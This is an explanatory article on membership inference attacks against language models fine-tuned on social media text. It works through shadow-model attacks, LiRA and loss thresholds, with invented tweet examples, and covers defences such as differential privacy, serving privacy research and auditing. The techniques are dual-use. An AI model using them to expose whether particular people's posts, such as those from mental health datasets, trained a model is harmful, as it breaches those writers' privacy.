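# Membership inference attacks on language models fine-tuned on social media text

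## What a membership inference attack asks and how its success is measured

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular piece of data was in a machine-learning model's training set. The attacker cannot see the training set and must judge from the model's behavior. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an outsider could tell whether a given person's genome had contributed to published statistics. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to machine learning. Such attacks are now the usual way to measure how much a model reveals about its training data.

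In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether particular data was used to train a model, called the *target model*. For example, someone with a copy of a Reddit comment might query a chatbot that a company has fine-tuned on Reddit comments to find out whether that comment was in the training set. The comment is a *member* if it was in the set and a *non-member* otherwise. This is a post-level attack. In a user-level attack, the aim is to find out whether the training set contained anything by a given person.

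### The membership game

To score attacks fairly, researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes one version. The challenger draws a training set from some population, such as all the comments on a forum, and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the challenger picks a random comment from the training set; if it lands tails, the challenger draws a comment from the same forum that was not in the training set. The attacker receives the comment and may query the model. The attacker may also draw more comments from the forum, which some attacks need to train imitations of the target model, known as shadow models. The attacker then labels the comment a member or non-member of the training set.

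If a fair coin decides whether the target record is in the training data, blind guessing is right half the time. *SoK* (2022), a systematic treatment of such privacy games, counts any advantage over that baseline as leaked membership information.

Member and non-member comments need to come from the same population. If every member dated from 2019 and every non-member from 2024, an attacker could succeed by spotting references to the news, and the score would not measure anything about the model. The coin flip is a convenience that makes half of all candidates members. The share is seldom half outside the laboratory, which changes how likely a positive answer is to be correct.

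### Fine-tuning and loss

To train a language model on tweets, developers almost always start with a base model, already trained on a very large general collection of text, and train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and the attacker's question concerns the smaller dataset.

Some fine-tuned models are classifiers, which take a post and output a probability for each label on a fixed list. Fine-tuning adjusts a classifier's weights so that the correct labels of the training posts become more probable. For instance, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025), in *ReDSM5*, fine-tuned two language models, BERT and Llama-3.2-1B, to mark Reddit posts for nine symptoms of depression. Other models are generators, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning a generator on posts makes the actual next token in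 each post more probable, and the model's output becomes closer in style to those posts. The University of Zurich experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) included a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. They chose comments that had won a "delta", which users there award to arguments that changed their mind.

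Both kinds of training reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. For a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 1.20 if it is 0.3. For a generator, the loss on a text is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over all the tokens.

Suppose the comment reads "my landlord sold the house" and each word is one token. The table gives invented probabilities for two generators that differ only in whether their training data included the comment.

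| Token | Probability if non-member | Negative log | Probability if member | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| landlord | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| sold | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| house | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **1.80** | | **0.93** |

Some papers report perplexity instead of the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it is about 6.0 for the first generator and 2.5 for the second.

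In the simplest attack, which Carlini and colleagues credit to Yeom and colleagues, the attacker computes the loss on the comment and answers "member" if it falls below some threshold. But a low loss has other causes. "Happy birthday to my best friend" will have a low loss under almost any language model, whether or not it was trained on that exact post, and Wu and Cao warn that a good large model predicts even unseen text well enough to cause many false alarms. One remedy is to compare the target's loss with that of a reference model not fine-tuned on the target's data, whose loss indicates how predictable the text is in itself.

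How much of this an attacker can compute depends on their access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can calculate every probability in the table exactly and inspect the model's internal workings. An interface that returns token probabilities gives the attacker enough to compute the loss. A classifier behind a web service typically returns a label with its confidence. Shokri and colleagues assumed that their attacker received a probability for every label but knew nothing about the model's internals. The hardest case is a chatbot that returns only text, where an attacker might enter the first half of a comment and check whether the chatbot produces the second half.

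The literature sorts attackers' access into black-box (queries only), grey-box (queries plus part of the training data or knowledge of its structure) and white-box (queries plus the model's internals). These labels are not very reliable, so it is safer to check what a given attack needs. Wu and Cao observe that some research described as black-box assumes grey-box knowledge, and their own definition of white-box access includes the whole training set, which would leave the attacker nothing to infer.

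### Scoring an attack

Most attacks produce a score for each text, and the attacker picks a threshold. Suppose an attacker uses the loss attack on four members with losses of 0.9, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, and four non-members with losses of 1.7, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.3. If the attacker flags every comment with a loss below 2.1, the attack catches three of the four members, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It also flags one of the four non-members, a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 removes the false positive but also lowers the TPR to 50%.

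The AUC, the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does, which here means having the lower loss. The eight comments make sixteen pairs of one member and one non-member, and the member has the lower loss in thirteen of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

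An attack that guesses at random flags members and non-members at the same rate, so a true positive rate (TPR) of 1% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% is no better than chance. A TPR of 10% at the same FPR means the attack flags members at ten times the rate of non-members.

Carlini and colleagues argue that TPR at a low FPR should replace average accuracy and AUC. They compare two hypothetical attacks on 10,000 users. The first identifies ten users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first gives answers that anyone could act on, because it exposes ten people.

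Real attacks can fail this way. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and kept the other 25,000 pictures as non-members. The loss attack reached 60% accuracy, but of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was zero. The attack was good at ruling out membership, since the 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members. Average accuracy hides this difference, and so does the AUC, more than half of which can come from thresholds at which the attack flags most non-members as members.

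A membership inference attack harms a person when somebody else can rely on its claim of membership, so the TPR at a low FPR matters most. Measuring it requires many non-members. With four, the smallest FPR above zero is 25%. With 500, an FPR of 1% allows five false alarms and an FPR of 0.1% allows none, so any TPR reported at 0.1% from a test that small deserves suspicion.

Users of these attacks differ in which errors they most need to avoid. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) keeps TPR at low FPR for privacy audits. For work such as copyright enforcement, where missing a member is the worse error, it proposes measuring the share of non-members that the attack correctly identifies while missing almost no members. A writer can tolerate false alarms when making a shortlist of posts to look into, but not when about to accuse a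 company.

### Why membership of a public post matters

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) point out in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that an attack threatens privacy only if it tells the attacker something new. They say this can happen because the record contains confidential details, or because the dataset comes from a sensitive context, such as a mental health study, so that membership alone reveals something about a person. For public posts, the second reason is usually the relevant one, since the attacker can already read the text.

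ReDSM5 is such a dataset. Bao, Pérez and Parapar started from sentences that clinical experts had labelled for symptoms of depression, recovered the 1,484 full Reddit posts behind them, and used 80% of the posts for training. Membership therefore means that a post came from a collection assembled to study depression, not that its writer was depressed. Using the stricter DSM-5 criteria, a psychologist found no symptoms in 392 of the posts, about a quarter, and the vocabulary of those posts suggests they are about gaming, fandom and hobbies. An attacker who treated membership as a diagnosis would misjudge some of those writers. Researchers with a licence can read ReDSM5 without an attack, so the danger lies with private collections of the same kind. In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer models, from the Gemma,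 Llama, Phi and Qwen families, on 762 sentences from Reddit communities about mental health.

Jebreel and colleagues doubt that membership attacks often do real harm, partly because people can deny being in a dataset. Unless the dataset covers a whole population, a matching record might belong to someone else with the same known attributes. This argument is reasonable for a table of ages and postcodes, or for a tweet that says "good morning". It is much weaker for a post of 295 words, the average length in ReDSM5, because two people will almost never write the same one.

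Membership inference also matters to people who delete their posts. Reddit automatically passes deletions on to the companies that license its data, according to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*, but users cannot check what happens to copies elsewhere. Even an honoured deletion only removes the post from a dataset, and any model already trained on it stays unchanged. Reddit's lawsuit concerns such copies. *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Reddit alleges the AI company Anthropic scraped users' comments to train its chatbot, and that Anthropic disputes the claims. In March 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court without deciding who was right, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo,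 2026). A writer who kept a copy of a deleted post could in principle test the model for it. The "attacker" would then be the aggrieved writer, using one of the few checks on unauthorised use that an outsider can run.

Suppose someone finds a draft post on a colleague's laptop and tests it against a model trained only on posts from an addiction forum. A reliable positive would tie the colleague to the forum, even if the account had a made-up name and the post had since disappeared. Pseudonyms already offer little protection. In the Zurich experiment, a language model used up to 100 of a user's past posts and comments to infer gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that moderators of the forum where the experiment took place called it unauthorised when they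 told users about it in April 2025.

Platforms also train on their users' posts. LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that in early November 2025 it would begin training its own generative models on European members' personal data. According to the Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), members can opt out, and LinkedIn added filters to exclude potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade union content. The Commission saw no need for further intervention at that point, but it did not approve the plan or find it compliant. LinkedIn's British terms go further and allow the use of members' data to "train, fine-tune, and evaluate" Microsoft's models, according to Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models*.

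Developers have two main kinds of defence for protecting the people behind the posts, regularisation and differential privacy. Regularisation changes training to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely, for example by stopping early or penalising large weights. It is usually meant to improve predictions on new data, so any privacy it provides is not guaranteed. Differential privacy gives a guarantee by adding noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. The noise limits how much one unit of data, such as a post or everything by one user, can change the distribution of possible trained models. The number ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Roughly, one unit can make any outcome of training at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, but the limit rises to nearly 3,000 times at ε = 8.

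## The shadow-model attack of Shokri et al.

An attacker using the loss attack has to pick a threshold, and the target model's output gives little help. A confidence of 0.97 in the correct label could be typical of members, or the model could be that confident about nearly everything. Shokri and colleagues addressed this by learning the difference between members and non-members from examples. The attacker does not know which records went into the target, but can train similar models, called shadow models, on other data and know exactly which records went into those. Many later attacks either use shadow models or try to avoid the computation needed to train them.

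### How shadow training works

The attack works on classifiers and has five steps.

1. The attacker collects labelled data similar to the target's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models, each on a different known subset of that data. If the attacker knows the target's architecture and training algorithm, the shadow models copy them. If the target came from a commercial training service, the attacker can pay the same service to train the shadow models.
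3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own members and with an equal number of non-members, and marks the outputs "in" or "out".
4. The attacker sorts the marked outputs by the record's correct label and trains one attack model per label. Each attack model is an ordinary classifier that takes a list of probabilities and returns the probability of "in".
5. The attacker sends the record in question to the target and passes the output to the attack model for that record's label.

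The method assumes that similar models, trained the same way on similar data, behave alike, so a pattern that separates the shadow models' members from their non-members should also work on the target. The shadow models' training sets may overlap with one another, but Shokri and colleagues kept them separate from the target's training set, which makes the attack harder. The attacker also needs the record's correct label, and with a tweet that can mean guessing how the developer's annotators labelled it.

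### An invented example with tweets

Suppose a charity has trained a classifier on 2,000 private tweets to label tweets as "anxious", "angry" or "neither". An attacker wants to know whether the tweet "third night awake, can't switch my head off" was in the training data.

The attacker collects and labels 8,000 similar tweets and trains four shadow models. For each one, the attacker draws 4,000 of the 8,000 tweets at random, trains the model on 2,000 and sets the other 2,000 aside. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own 4,000 tweets. This produces 16,000 outputs, half labelled "in" (from tweets the model was trained on) and half "out". If 30% of the tweets are anxious, the attack model for that label trains on 4,800 outputs.

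A real attack model would probably be a small neural network that takes all three probabilities as input. The table below is a simpler substitute that uses only the probability of the correct label.

| Shadow model's confidence in "anxious" | "In" outputs | "Out" outputs | Share "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 600 | 700 | 46% |
| Below 0.80 | 300 | 1,200 | 20% |

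The target returns 0.97 for "anxious", 0.02 for "angry" and 0.01 for "neither". The 0.97 falls in the top row, so the attacker estimates a 75% chance that the tweet is a member. An attacker who flagged every tweet in the top row would catch 1,500 of the 2,400 members (a TPR of 62.5%), with an FPR of 21%.

The same confidence can imply a different chance of membership under another label. Suppose angry tweets are rare, and the shadow models seldom assign high confidence to ones outside their training data. Of 450 outputs above 0.95 for "angry", 400 might be "in", so a confidence of 0.97 would suggest an 89% chance of membership. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained a separate attack model for each label.

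### Where the shadow data comes from

The attacker in the example had thousands of real tweets. Shokri and colleagues also tested attackers with less to work with.

Shokri and colleagues simulated an attacker who has a noisy version of the right kind of data, using check-ins from Foursquare, a location-sharing network. Each record lists which parts of Bangkok and which types of venue a user had visited. With clean shadow data, the attack's precision (the share of flagged records that are members) was 67.8%. Corrupting 10% of the features in the shadow data lowered it only to 66.6%, and corrupting 20% lowered it to 61.3%.

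Another attacker knows only population statistics, such as how many shoppers buy each product. Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 artificial shopping records by drawing each product independently at its known frequency. The attack had a precision of 79.5% with shadow models trained on these records, compared with 93.5% with shadow models trained on real data.

An attacker with no data can generate shadow data by querying the target model. The attacker starts from a random record and repeatedly changes some of its features, keeping a change only if the target's confidence in a chosen label does not fall. Each step changes up to 128 of the 600 features, and fewer after a run of failures. Once the chosen label is the most probable one and its probability exceeds 0.2, the record becomes a candidate for the shadow data. Each finished record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records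 in the experiment needed about 4.7 million queries. The attack had a precision of 89.6% but found only 53% of members, and its precision was below 10% for a few rare labels.

Shokri and colleagues warn that this synthesis may fail when the attacker cannot search the possible inputs efficiently, as with high-resolution images. It probably has the same problem with tweets, since swapping random words seldom produces anything a person would post. But an attacker interested in social media rarely needs synthesis, because similar public posts are easy to collect.

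### What the experiments found

The best-known results concern shopping histories. Each record showed which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the target model was trained on 10,000 records to sort customers into 100 shopping styles. Using 20 shadow models, Shokri and colleagues reported a median accuracy of 94% against a model trained by Google's service and 74% against one trained by Amazon's with default settings. These figures are the median precision across the 100 labels, on a test set in which half the records were members. Because the attack identified nearly every member, the false-positive rates were roughly 6% and 35%, both too high to support a claim that a particular person's record was in the training data.

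The hospital experiment used Texas discharge records, which include diagnoses and causes of injury, to train a model that predicted a patient's main procedure. The attack's precision exceeded 70% for half of the 100 procedures and 85% for more than 20 of them. Its overall precision was lower (see the table of results for Google-trained models). The train-test gap is the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on unseen data.

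| Dataset | Labels | Shadow models | Train-test gap (points) | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 20 | 0.6 | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 50 | 5.6 | 51.7% |
| Bangkok check-ins | 30 | 60 | 32.7 | 67.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 10 | 15.1 | 65.7% |
| Shopping | 2 | 20 | 1.5 | 50.5% |
| Shopping | 10 | 20 | 13.3 | 55.0% |
| Shopping | 20 | 20 | 21.9 | 59.0% |
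| Shopping | 50 | 20 | 30.7 | 86.0% |
| Shopping | 100 | 20 | 34.0 | 93.5% |

On the shopping data, precision rises from chance to 93.5% as the number of labels grows. Shokri and colleagues explain that a model with more labels has to extract more distinctive features from its training data, and that its output gives the attacker more numbers to use. A two-label classifier effectively returns one number, since its two probabilities add up to 1. But the gap between training and test accuracy also widens as labels are added, so it is unclear from these rows how much of the effect comes from the number of labels itself.

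The gap between training and test accuracy only partly explains how much a model leaks. The check-in model and the 50-label shopping model have similar gaps, but the attack was far more precise on the shopping model. On the 100-label shopping task, Amazon's default model had a wider gap than Google's (47 points against 34) but leaked less. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also affect leakage.

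Many tweet classifiers have only two or three labels, and the attack's accuracy was close to guessing on both two-label tasks that Shokri et al. tested. Those two models were barely overfitted, though, so having few labels may not protect a classifier that has trained for too long on too few tweets. A text generator chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, which may give an attacker much more information.

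### Hiding the output and regularising the model

Shokri and colleagues tried four defences on neural networks they had trained themselves. Three of these change only what the model returns. The developer can release only the most probable labels, round the probabilities, or raise the "temperature", the constant by which the model divides its raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The fourth defence, L2 regularisation, changes the training by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and a setting called λ controls the penalty's strength.

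| Defence | Shopping: model accuracy | Shopping: attack accuracy | Hospital: model accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Top three probabilities only | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Top probability only | 66% | 89% | 55% | 82% |
| Top label, no probability | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Rounding to three decimals | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
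| Temperature 5 | 66% | 88% | 55% | 79% |
| Temperature 20 | 66% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| L2, λ = 0.0001 | 68% | 87% | 56% | 80% |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| L2, strongest tested | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Trimming or rounding the model's output probabilities barely weakened the attack. Even a model that returned only a label leaked some information, because it mislabelled non-members differently from members. Moderate regularisation worked better, and on the shopping data it also raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 72%, because the original model was badly overfitted. The strongest penalty (λ = 0.01 for shopping and 0.005 for hospital stays) left the attack little better than guessing, but the hospital model's accuracy fell to 35%.

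### Attacks with one shadow model or none

Training dozens of models through a paid service is expensive, so Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested in *ML-Leaks* whether an attacker needs that many. They trained one shadow model and one attack model. The attack model used only the three highest probabilities, so it did not need the record's correct label. Against a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures with 100 labels, this attack had 95% precision and a 95% TPR. Ten shadow models with 100 attack models did no better, with 95% precision and a 94% TPR. On four other datasets, going from one shadow model to ten made no significant difference.

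The CIFAR-100 target model was easy to attack because its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on its training images than on new ones. A crude attack is enough when the gap is that large.

Salem and colleagues also found that the shadow data need not resemble the target's. They trained a shadow model on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups, and used it to attack the picture classifier with 94% precision. Such a shadow model provides examples of how an overfitted model's probabilities differ between members and non-members, rather than imitating the target. That difference can look much the same for messages and pictures. When the target was instead a classifier of the newsgroup messages, the attack had 88% precision with a shadow model trained on other messages and 93% with one trained on shopping records.

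Their simplest attack uses no shadow model. The attacker flags a record if the target's highest probability exceeds a threshold set by querying the target with random inputs. On most datasets, this attack did only slightly worse than the others, again against models with large gaps.

*SocInf* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied the shadow-model idea to health-related social media data. Researchers build classifiers that look for signs of mental illness in such data, and sometimes let the public query them. The attacker trains a "mimic model" whose predictions resemble the public model's, and uses it to learn how predictions on training records differ from predictions on other records. Liu and colleagues attacked models from XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), logistic regression and an online cloud platform. Accuracy averaged 73% and reached 83% at best, while precision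 averaged 84% and reached 91%. If half of the test records were members, the averages imply that the attack identified about 57% of members (the TPR) and wrongly flagged about 11% of non-members (the FPR). That is worrying for a mental health dataset, despite the false positives.

### Comparing a text with itself: LiRA

The attack model in the tweet example treats every anxious tweet with a confidence of 0.97 the same way. But some tweets are so plainly anxious that any decent classifier would reach 0.97 without training on them. Carlini and colleagues addressed this with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which measures how models behave on a particular record when they have trained on it and when they have not.

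The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that includes the record being tested, and notes each model's confidence *p* in the correct label. Confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts them to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives values that are roughly normally distributed. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it, then computes how much more likely the target model's value is under the first distribution than under the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate catches more members than one based on the true likelihood ratio, which LiRA approximates.

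Here are invented results for the sleepless tweet and a second anxious tweet written in heavy slang. The spread is the standard deviation on the converted scale and is the same for both curves.

| | Sleepless tweet | Slang tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, "out" models | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Average confidence, "in" models | 0.993 | 0.95 |
| Spread | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Target's confidence | 0.97 | 0.90 |
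| Estimate from the earlier table | 75% member | 46% member |
| Likelihood ratio | about 80 to 1 against membership | about 8 to 1 for membership |

Both verdicts are reversed. The target is very confident about the sleepless tweet, but no more confident than models that never trained on it. A model that never trained on the slang tweet would be unlikely to have a confidence of 0.90 in it.

Fitting curves also lets LiRA work at very low FPRs. An attacker who only checks whether the target is more confident than every "out" model cannot aim for an FPR below one divided by the number of those models, which is about 0.4% for 256 models. A fitted curve lets the attacker aim for a lower FPR, provided the bell shape holds in the tail.

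Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models to compare LiRA with a version of Shokri's attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, Shokri's attack caught 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, while LiRA caught 8.4% and 27.6%. Part of LiRA's advantage came from querying the target with shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. Without them, it caught 5.6% of members on CIFAR-10.

The gain on text was smaller. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on half of a set of one million sentences from Wikipedia articles. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 1.4% of members and the plain loss attack identified 0.1%. A simpler method, which subtracts the average loss of the "out" models from the target's loss, identified 1.1%, so most of the benefit for this model came from adjusting for how predictable each sentence was.

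The attacker must train new "in" models for every new batch of texts. Carlini and colleagues therefore offer an offline version that uses only "out" models, trained in advance, and flags a record if the target model's confidence on it is improbably high compared with theirs. On CIFAR-10, this version identified 7.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) re-tested LiRA under harder conditions in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, using image datasets and Shokri's shopping data. Their attacker still had 256 shadow models but had to set the threshold from those models, whereas earlier tests had tuned it on the target's own members. The actual false positive rate (FPR) then differed from the intended one. Standard measures against overfitting weakened the attack considerably. At extremely low FPRs, the set of flagged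 records changed greatly from one training run to the next, but the ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable. An auditor can therefore put more trust in LiRA's ranking than in a short list of flagged texts from a single run.

### The cost for language models

Shadow training takes roughly the compute needed to train the target, multiplied by the number of shadow models. Even for small image classifiers, this can be substantial. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues put a single LiRA run on CIFAR-10 at about six days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For a large language model trained from scratch, training even one shadow model is usually infeasible.

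Shadow models for a fine-tuned model take less computation to train if the base model is public, because the attacker can start each one from the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning. But if one fine-tuning run takes two hours, 256 runs take about three weeks on the same machine. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls retraining the main obstacle to routine, large-scale privacy audits with attacks of this kind.

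Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the full LiRA attack on language models. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on web text. Each attack used 128 shadow models. For models trained for one pass over their data, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, and the AUC for the billion-parameter model was only 0.553.

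More shadow models would not have raised the AUC much. Going from one to eight raised it by 13.3% and going from eight to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, but doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%.

Repeated training made more difference. The attack's AUC against a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass through the training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same design for two passes through half as much data, the AUC rose to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning often involves several passes through a small dataset, so the single-pass results probably understate the risk for a model fine-tuned on posts. However, the most exposed texts tended to be long, so people who write tweets should be at less risk than people who write long Reddit posts.

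Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were in it. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of making the model reproduce even the most extractable of those 713. LiRA can therefore detect a training text that the model will almost never output.

### Cheaper substitutes

Several recent attacks are designed to get the benefit of many shadow models while training fewer. An attacker trains ordinary shadow models without using the target, so they vary a lot, and the attacker needs many of them to average out that variation. Du and colleagues instead train a few models to match the target's outputs directly. Their attack outperformed earlier ones with less than 5% of the computation, but they tested it only on classifiers.

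Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training only small added matrices. They fine-tune once on shadow data, save the matrices at intervals, and fit a normal distribution to the saved values. Each random draw from that distribution gives a "virtual" shadow model with almost no extra computation. In their tests, this beat standard attacks that use separately trained shadow models. The target models answered questions about documents and medical images, so how well the method works on models fine-tuned only on text is still unknown.

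An attacker may not need shadow models for a text model fine-tuned with LoRA. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) compared reference models, including shadow models fine-tuned on similar news, in attacks on models fine-tuned on news. The public base model without any fine-tuning worked best, and using it requires no extra data or training.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a lighter version of Shokri et al.'s attack to a newer kind of text generator, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The attack used three fine-tuned shadow models and one classifier trained on their pooled outputs. Most versions of it beat SAMA, an existing attack, on most of the six kinds of text tested.

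Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, go further and use shadow models that are not matched to any particular target. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows which texts went into it, so labelled examples are easy to produce. The team fine-tuned each of ten models on three collections of text and trained one attack model on all 30 combinations. The attack model compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with the base model's at each token. It worked on models and datasets it had not trained on. Across seven new standard transformer models, the average AUC was 0.908, and the TPR was 17.1% at an FPR of 0.1%.

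Training the attack model on more combinations helped more than training it on more texts from one combination. In a separate comparison, an attack model trained on 600 texts from each of the 30 combinations reached an AUC of 0.860, while one trained on 18,000 texts from a single combination reached 0.796. The attacker still needs a score for every possible token from both the target and its base model, and a chatbot that returns only text does not provide these scores. Ilić and colleagues also tested the attack on news, Wikipedia articles and computer code, which tend to be longer and tidier than tweets.

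## How overfitting exposes training data

An attacker who cannot train shadow models still needs a threshold for the loss attack. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set the threshold at the target model's average training loss, which developers often publish. The attack then needs only one query per record. Yeom and colleagues compared its results with those of Shokri et al.'s shadow-model attack on three image datasets, using equal numbers of members and non-members.

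| Dataset | Precision, loss threshold | Precision, shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 72–74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | over 99% |

Both attacks identified more than 99% of members. On the digits, they flagged almost everything as a member, so about half of their positives were wrong. On CIFAR-100, the loss-threshold attack used one query and one published number, and came fairly close to matching an attack that needs many trained models. The loss threshold worked better the more a model overfitted, and Yeom and colleagues set out to define that relationship exactly.

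### From the generalisation gap to the attacker's advantage

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap measures this difference: it is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Yeom and colleagues measure the attacker's success by the membership advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

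They calculate the exact relationship between the two quantities for a simple attacker. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and a maximum, B. The attacker answers "member" with probability 1 − loss/B, so it always gives that answer for a record with zero loss, never for a record with loss B, and half the time for a record with loss B/2.

1. The TPR is the average of 1 − loss/B over members, or 1 − (average member loss)/B.
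2. The FPR is the same average over non-members, or 1 − (average non-member loss)/B.
3. Subtracting the FPR from the TPR leaves (average non-member loss − average member loss)/B, which is the generalisation gap divided by B.

In the coin-flip game, this attacker's accuracy is (gap/B + 1)/2, as *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) restates the result.

In the earlier scoring example with eight comments, the members' losses average 1.725 and the non-members' 2.525, a gap of 0.8. If no loss can exceed 4, the attacker has a TPR of 56.9% and an FPR of 36.9%, so the advantage is 0.8/4 = 0.2. But flagging every comment with a loss below 2.1, as in that example, gives an advantage of 0.5. The formula only measures the success of one weak attack, and better attacks can exceed it, so a small value doesn't mean the training data is safe.

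For a classifier, one can count the loss as 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong. B is then 1, and the attack answers "member" whenever the model labels the record correctly. If a classifier labels 95% of its training tweets correctly and 80% of new ones, the attack's advantage is the difference, 15 percentage points. This probably explains why Shokri et al. could attack a shopping model that returned only a label. If that model was right about nearly all of its training records and 66% of new ones, the formula gives an attack accuracy of about 67%, and they measured 66%.

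This guaranteed leak may be of little use. The attack on the tweet classifier also flags 80% of non-members, so only 54% of the tweets it flags in a balanced test are members.

### Losses with no upper limit

A language model's loss has no natural upper bound B, since it grows without limit as the probability of a token approaches zero. An attacker could choose a B larger than the loss on any real text, but this would shrink the guaranteed advantage. Raising B from 4 to 20 lowers the advantage against the eight comments from 0.2 to 0.04, although the comments and their losses are the same.

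A few extreme texts can also produce most of the gap in average loss between members and non-members. Suppose 1% of comments are strings of random characters, and the model's loss is 50 higher on unseen strings than on those it memorised in training. All other comments have the same losses whether or not they are members. The average gap is then 0.5, which looks large next to typical losses of 2 or 3. But an attacker who uses only the loss can rule out just the 1% of non-members that are random strings, so the attack's advantage is 0.01.

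One fix is to cap every loss at a chosen value B before averaging. The formula then holds exactly, but only for the gap in capped losses, which can be much smaller than the gap a developer would report. Perplexity, like loss, has no upper limit, so the same caution applies to a gap in perplexity.

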